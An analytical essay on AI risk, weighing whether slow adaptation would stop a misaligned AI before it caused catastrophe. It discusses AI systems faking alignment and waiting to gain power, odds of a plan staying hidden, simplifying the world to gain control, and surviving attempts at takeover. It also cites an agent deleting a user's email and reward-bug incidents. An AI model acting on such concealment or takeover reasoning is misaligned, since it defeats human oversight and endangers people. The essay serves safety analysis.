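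One reply to the essay accepts the point about short tasks but argues that the evidence about executives is weak, because executives are still unusually intelligent, also rely on long experience, and aren't perfectly selected by companies. The reply also argues that training for short tasks could produce long-term planning anyway. If developers penalise cheating they discover weeks later, a system may learn to cheat only in ways that stay hidden longer.

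Chaos also seems to limit forecasts over months less than the argument implies. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times. If errors doubled every 30 days, superforecasters would have needed information 256 times as accurate to do this, which they surely didn't have. The argument may still be right over decades. The long-range study mentioned in Astral Codex Ten covers 25-year forecasts by people, not AI systems.

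A small advantage in prediction can add up over many decisions. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets of the same size, but the advantage hardly matters in a single bet. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for a plan that has to work the first time and can't be corrected along the way.

Current systems can predict the results of their actions in games with fixed rules, especially when they can check their predictions against earlier moves. But they have done badly at predicting fatal moves in those games, and leading models from late 2025 could barely tell whether their own code would work. Researchers have done little to measure how well these systems predict opponents who notice their actions and change tactics, and winning forecasting tournaments is weak evidence of that ability.

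## Would slow adaptation prevent a catastrophe?

The conclusion of the fragility argument is that an AI system's competence falls before the system can do the greatest harm. But a system that learns slowly could still do that harm before its competence falls, or face people who adapt even more slowly. Its mistakes could also cause the harm.

### Skills that need practice

AI companies are trying to automate AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. Some people expect such systems to become superhuman at almost everything soon afterwards, without leaving the data centre. But *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports no consensus among experts on whether progress would speed up or level off as AI does more of the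 research.

Reed thinks a system confined to a data centre would stay bad at most things, because it couldn't practise them. Programming is an exception because programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is practising the job. For most other work, the internet has plenty of descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because the system would still need some record of the steps to learn from.

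A company could have its models invent practice problems, but it would then need a way to tell real progress from progress on those problems alone. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. He is even more doubtful about simulating markets, because nobody knows what people want until someone offers it to them. He gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his plan has almost no predictive value by about the fifth minute.

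Reed doubts that the system could skip the practice and learn quickly after it left the data centre, because researchers can't perfect a method of learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

If he is right, a system that escaped from an isolated data centre would be clumsy at dealing with people who opposed it. His argument is much less reassuring about a system that already works throughout the economy, because that system would have had practice. He expects superintelligence to arrive in this second way. Wide use may also keep changing which tasks need doing, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley. If so, a company would have to keep deploying its models to stay good at the next task.

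### How far learning transfers

One objection to Reed is that practice at some tasks helps with others. *State of play of AI progress*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, mostly supports him. In its account, generalisation happens sometimes, but researchers solve most domains by working on them directly. The strongest evidence against Reed is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and most of that rise came after he published his essay in May 2026. But those games have fixed rules, and nobody in them changes tactics in response to the player.

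Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises a different objection, based on the distinction between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning program AlphaZero can master both games. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people now use it to study string theory. AI researchers in a data centre could therefore develop a fast learning method on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or badly designed government software, and on a few real jobs. This is a good answer to Reed's claim about continual learning, but it shows only that researchers could recognise such a method if they found one, not that one exists.

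The system would still need data from each job. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience to learn from. It expects companies in competitive industries to share such data eventually, perhaps in exchange for a private version of the model. It also expects AI to automate most work in those industries within about a year of a rapid improvement in AI software.

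Those 300 years of work would cover only four months of history. If a certain machine fault happens at each workplace once every 20 years, the recordings should contain about 15 examples. If a financial crisis hits all the workplaces together once every 20 years, the recordings have less than a 2% chance of containing one. Recording many workplaces at once is a faster way to collect ordinary experience, but people still have to wait for rare events that affect every workplace together. The recordings would also show the job as it was before AI took it over.

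Forethought concedes that early AI researchers will probably learn less efficiently than people, which could matter if they invent new AI methods. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. No such material will exist for the new methods, so the systems may fall below human level at the research they had been leading. This is the fragility argument on a small scale, because the systems' own success makes their training out of date. Forethought expects the problem to slow progress but not stop it, since the systems can write their own practice material and improve how they learn, and would be surprised if problems of this kind more than doubled the time needed.

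### Harm that comes first

A system that doesn't learn can still use what it knows for a while. Suppose a system in the tracking model starts with a perfect estimate and can do its task until its error reaches 0.1. If the target moves by 0.001 per step, the system has 100 steps. If its own actions make the target move ten times as fast, it has ten. Slow learning can't prevent harm that takes only five steps, because the system can still do its task for that long in both cases.

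An AI system can do damage without adapting to anything, as in two of the accidents collected in Ihor Kendiukhov's 2026 paper *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of AI alignment had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email.

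The damage in both cases was small, and a catastrophe usually needs more steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path from an accident to a permanent loss into several transitions. The harm has to spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, and then people have to fail to survive or recover. Because people live in many places and circumstances, even an unprecedented global disaster needn't kill everyone or end civilisation for good. Each transition needs its own explanation, and each may give people time to respond. An AI system's slow learning matters more when the system has to manage more of these transitions itself.

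Some harmful processes continue without the system that started them, as a financial panic can continue after the first seller has left the market. Slow adaptation does not protect against these processes. Whether they become catastrophes depends on how well people can interrupt them.

### Slowing down

A system could also act more slowly so that its knowledge keeps up with the changes it makes. In the tracking model, if the system's own actions cause all the drift, acting at a tenth of the speed while still getting new readings at the old rate cuts its typical error by a little more than half. If other people cause half of the drift, the same slowdown cuts the error by only 18%, because the drift they cause continues at the same rate.

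Small, reversible steps also help because a mistake in one of them does little damage, so the system can learn from it. This works only if small steps show what a large one would do, and if the plan never has to pass a point after which it can't be reversed.

In the extreme case, an AI system could wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI systems with the wrong goals might pretend to share human goals, during training and afterwards, so that they can gain power later. Waiting might also make their surroundings easier to deal with, because people may become less careful with each year that nothing goes wrong and give AI systems more access to their accounts and decisions.

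But waiting is risky for the system. Suppose people have a 1% chance each day of discovering what it is doing. A plan that takes 100 days then has a 37% chance of staying hidden, while one that takes 1,000 days has a chance of about 0.004%. Waiting would be much safer if the risk of discovery depended on the number of actions rather than days. The developers may also replace the system in the meantime, and its replacement may not have the same goals.

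Competition can rule out a slow pace. A cautious trading fund may lose its best opportunities to a faster one, and an AI system that expects rivals to act first has a reason to hurry. Developers face this pressure too. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published on his site in August 2026, Patel points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from their work for customers, a company that delayed a release this long would lose four months of learning.

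Patel also expects this kind of learning to weaken companies' pre-release safety checks, because a model that changes every day soon differs from the one they tested. He suggests inspecting models monthly or quarterly instead. Even then, a model with daily updates would change about 90 times between quarterly inspections. Solving slow adaptation could therefore remove one weakness of AI systems while making them harder to supervise.

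### Simplifying the surroundings

A system can make the world simpler instead of learning to understand a complicated one. Warehouse robots often work in fenced areas with marked floors, where they don't have to cope with passers-by. An AI system that handled a company's purchasing could require every supplier to use the same form and the same delivery times. Each supplier that agreed would make the next week's orders easier to predict.

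To do this, the system needs power over others or an offer they will accept. This would probably be easier for a popular product than for a system that people were trying to shut down, because opponents have good reasons to remain unpredictable. A simplified environment can also leave the system helpless when something outside that environment breaks. For example, if every supplier uses the same delivery company, one strike can stop all the deliveries.

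Dependence on AI systems could simplify the world even if nobody has a hostile plan. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path in which people hand over more and more important decisions until they lose both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. People could hand over decisions and still avoid this outcome if they kept the right and the ability to take them back. But the process could be gradual, and the institutions that might have resisted it would be adjusting to the AI systems.

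### People have to adapt too

Rapid change also makes it harder for people to supervise AI. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop AI systems. If capabilities grow faster than this capacity, the gap between them widens. They add that a wider gap isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing safeguards may be stronger than currently needed. They also say there is no agreed way to measure either the capabilities or the capacity.

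Suppose that, in the tracking model, an AI system and a regulator follow the same changing figure, and the system needs a hundred times as much experience as the regulator. If both get results equally often, the system's typical error is about 4.6 times as large as the regulator's. If the system gets results every day and the regulator every quarter, their typical errors are within 4% of each other. Faster change increases both errors by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

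Slow adaptation can affect whether the AI system or its regulator fails, because they may need different levels of accuracy. A regulator that has to catch every serious problem could fail even when its error is smaller than the system's. But if the system has to be right many times in a row and the regulator has to catch it only once, the system could fail despite having the smaller error.

Kendiukhov thinks that most stories about AI takeover overestimate how competently people would respond. He is less worried about an extremely capable AI defeating a reasonably competent civilisation than about a moderately capable one that people fail to stop because officials ignore early warnings, companies skip a safety method to avoid a 2% rise in costs, or some people openly help the AI because they like its goals or profit from them. The accidents he describes make this believable, but he chose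 them to illustrate carelessness, so they don't show how often people fail to respond. In both the OpenAI and the email cases, somebody did notice the problem.

Slow adaptation matters less if safeguards work without anyone having to learn. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can survive the first days of a new kind of computer attack without understanding it. People can also use AI systems to adapt faster, as Hugging Face did when it ended the July attack with help from an openly available model.

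### Danger from mistakes

A loss of competence, treated so far as protection, can also be a danger, because a system that misunderstands its situation may still control money, machines or research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes among its paths to extinction an advanced AI system that transforms the economy so quickly that it fails to recognise or deal with the side effects.

In *Tim Hua's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, Hua calls overconfidence in early advanced AI systems an existential problem. Even if it shared its developers' goals, an overconfident system might build a more powerful successor or design a new institution that seems safe but turns out to be disastrous.

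One participant replied that a system clever enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and correct for it. Another expected the first such systems to notice the problem but doubted they could fix it without getting worse at other things. This second participant observed that most very successful people are not the best judges of how likely they are to be right.

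Later in the discussion, a participant guessed that there was a "maybe 30%" chance that the first AIs capable of "scary things" would be much worse than humans at learning from their mistakes. Examples included building a more capable successor, doing significant biological engineering, and managing an infrastructure project of global importance, such as covering the Sahara with solar panels. No calculation supports the number, but the reasons behind it are more specific. A system may do badly where checking the right answer takes it a lot of resources, or where people notice patterns in the data that it misses. It may also have neglected a question that was unimportant until the world changed.

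The participants disagreed mainly about whether a system would be overconfident in general. One thought this unlikely, because the system could discover its overconfidence through many kinds of experiment, and found poor predictions in areas with little data more plausible. This distinction is reasonable but not very reassuring here, since a system that has just transformed its surroundings has little data about the new ones. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents were also badly overconfident, although data on programming are plentiful.

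A more intelligent system would avoid some of these mistakes, but it could also attempt more. If a new system makes half as many serious mistakes per major project but carries out three times as many projects, the total number of serious mistakes rises by 50%. The system is safer overall only if its mistakes per project fall by a larger factor than its number of projects grows.

A LessWrong writer argued in 2025 that even a superintelligent AI would make mistakes, because practical skill comes from trying things and failing. If the system tried something radically new, it could not rely on anyone's earlier experience. The writer thought this might slightly reduce the risk of deliberate harm but would add a risk of accidents, such as a disastrous physics experiment. A system that took this danger into account might also become cautious and refuse some requests.

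Commenters objected, among other things, that people make mistakes too and still easily dominate chimpanzees. Another objection was that a dangerous plan might not need anything radically new. A person might be able to work it out with a thousand years to think and a hundred simultaneous first attempts, of which only one had to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 99.4%. But attempts based on the same misunderstanding would tend to fail together, and a hundred attempts would be hard to hide.

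A third commenter expected an extremely intelligent system to make almost no mistakes, because it could fit a simulation to its data. A simulation of a million identical molecules needs only one set of rules, so it takes far less data to fit than a model with a million separate parts. This argument is good for physics and chemistry but weaker for societies, since people aren't identical and may change their behaviour when they learn that something is predicting it. The commenter allowed one exception, that a system can't simulate an even more intelligent system without building it.

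### Random mistakes or a consistent goal?

Whether a confused system causes accidents or pursues a harmful goal depends partly on how consistent its errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had several models answer the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. They divided the error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't:

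error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. On tests of science, programming and safety, it was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and often less consistent on hard ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

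Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when random error falls. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a stronger one has 1 and 3. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although both kinds of error fall. Combining attempts can also make a system more consistent. If the stronger model averages ten independent answers, its variance falls to 0.3 and its error-incoherence to 23%. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced incoherence. A system can average answers while it plans, but it can't average the results of an action it can take only once.

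### Failure, accident or lasting control

An AI system that learns slowly is more likely to fail if it tries to seize control. One reply to Hua predicts that the first AI systems with harmful goals will misjudge their chances and fail partway through. But overconfidence would also lead to more attempts. If ten systems each tried with a 1% chance of success, and nobody became more careful after the first failure, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. Slow learning therefore protects people much better if they learn from the failures. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post hopes for a near miss that does severe damage and makes organisations more careful, while Kendiukhov worries that people will ignore even deaths.

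Slow adaptation makes an accidental disaster more likely when the system keeps acting on outdated knowledge. It helps prevent one only if the system becomes too confused to act, or if somebody notices in time and stops it. Many disasters don't depend on how the system adapts. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing a system with little autonomy.

A large accident could also end AI development without ending humanity, because AI research relies on so many things working. Another commenter on Kendiukhov's post imagines bots that are good at hacking and fraud but bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams and faulty software until people go back to paper, and chip production mostly stops.

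Of these three outcomes, slow adaptation makes only a lasting takeover less likely. The system would have to keep control while people resisted, equipment broke down and its own actions changed the conditions it worked in. If it had a 95% chance of handling each unexpected change, and one failure would end its control, its chance of getting through 50 changes would be about 8%. At 99%, it would be about 61%. A commenter on Reed's essay goes further and suggests that nearly everything an AI system had learned would be useless once it had killed everyone.

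The calculation no longer holds if the system can recover from failures, which might become easier once nobody is left to exploit them. The system could also use the time it gained to build a faster-learning successor, though the successor might have different goals. Slow adaptation would help least if people lost control gradually and without resisting. The system wouldn't need to keep up with the world by itself, because people would keep retraining it and rearranging their institutions around it.
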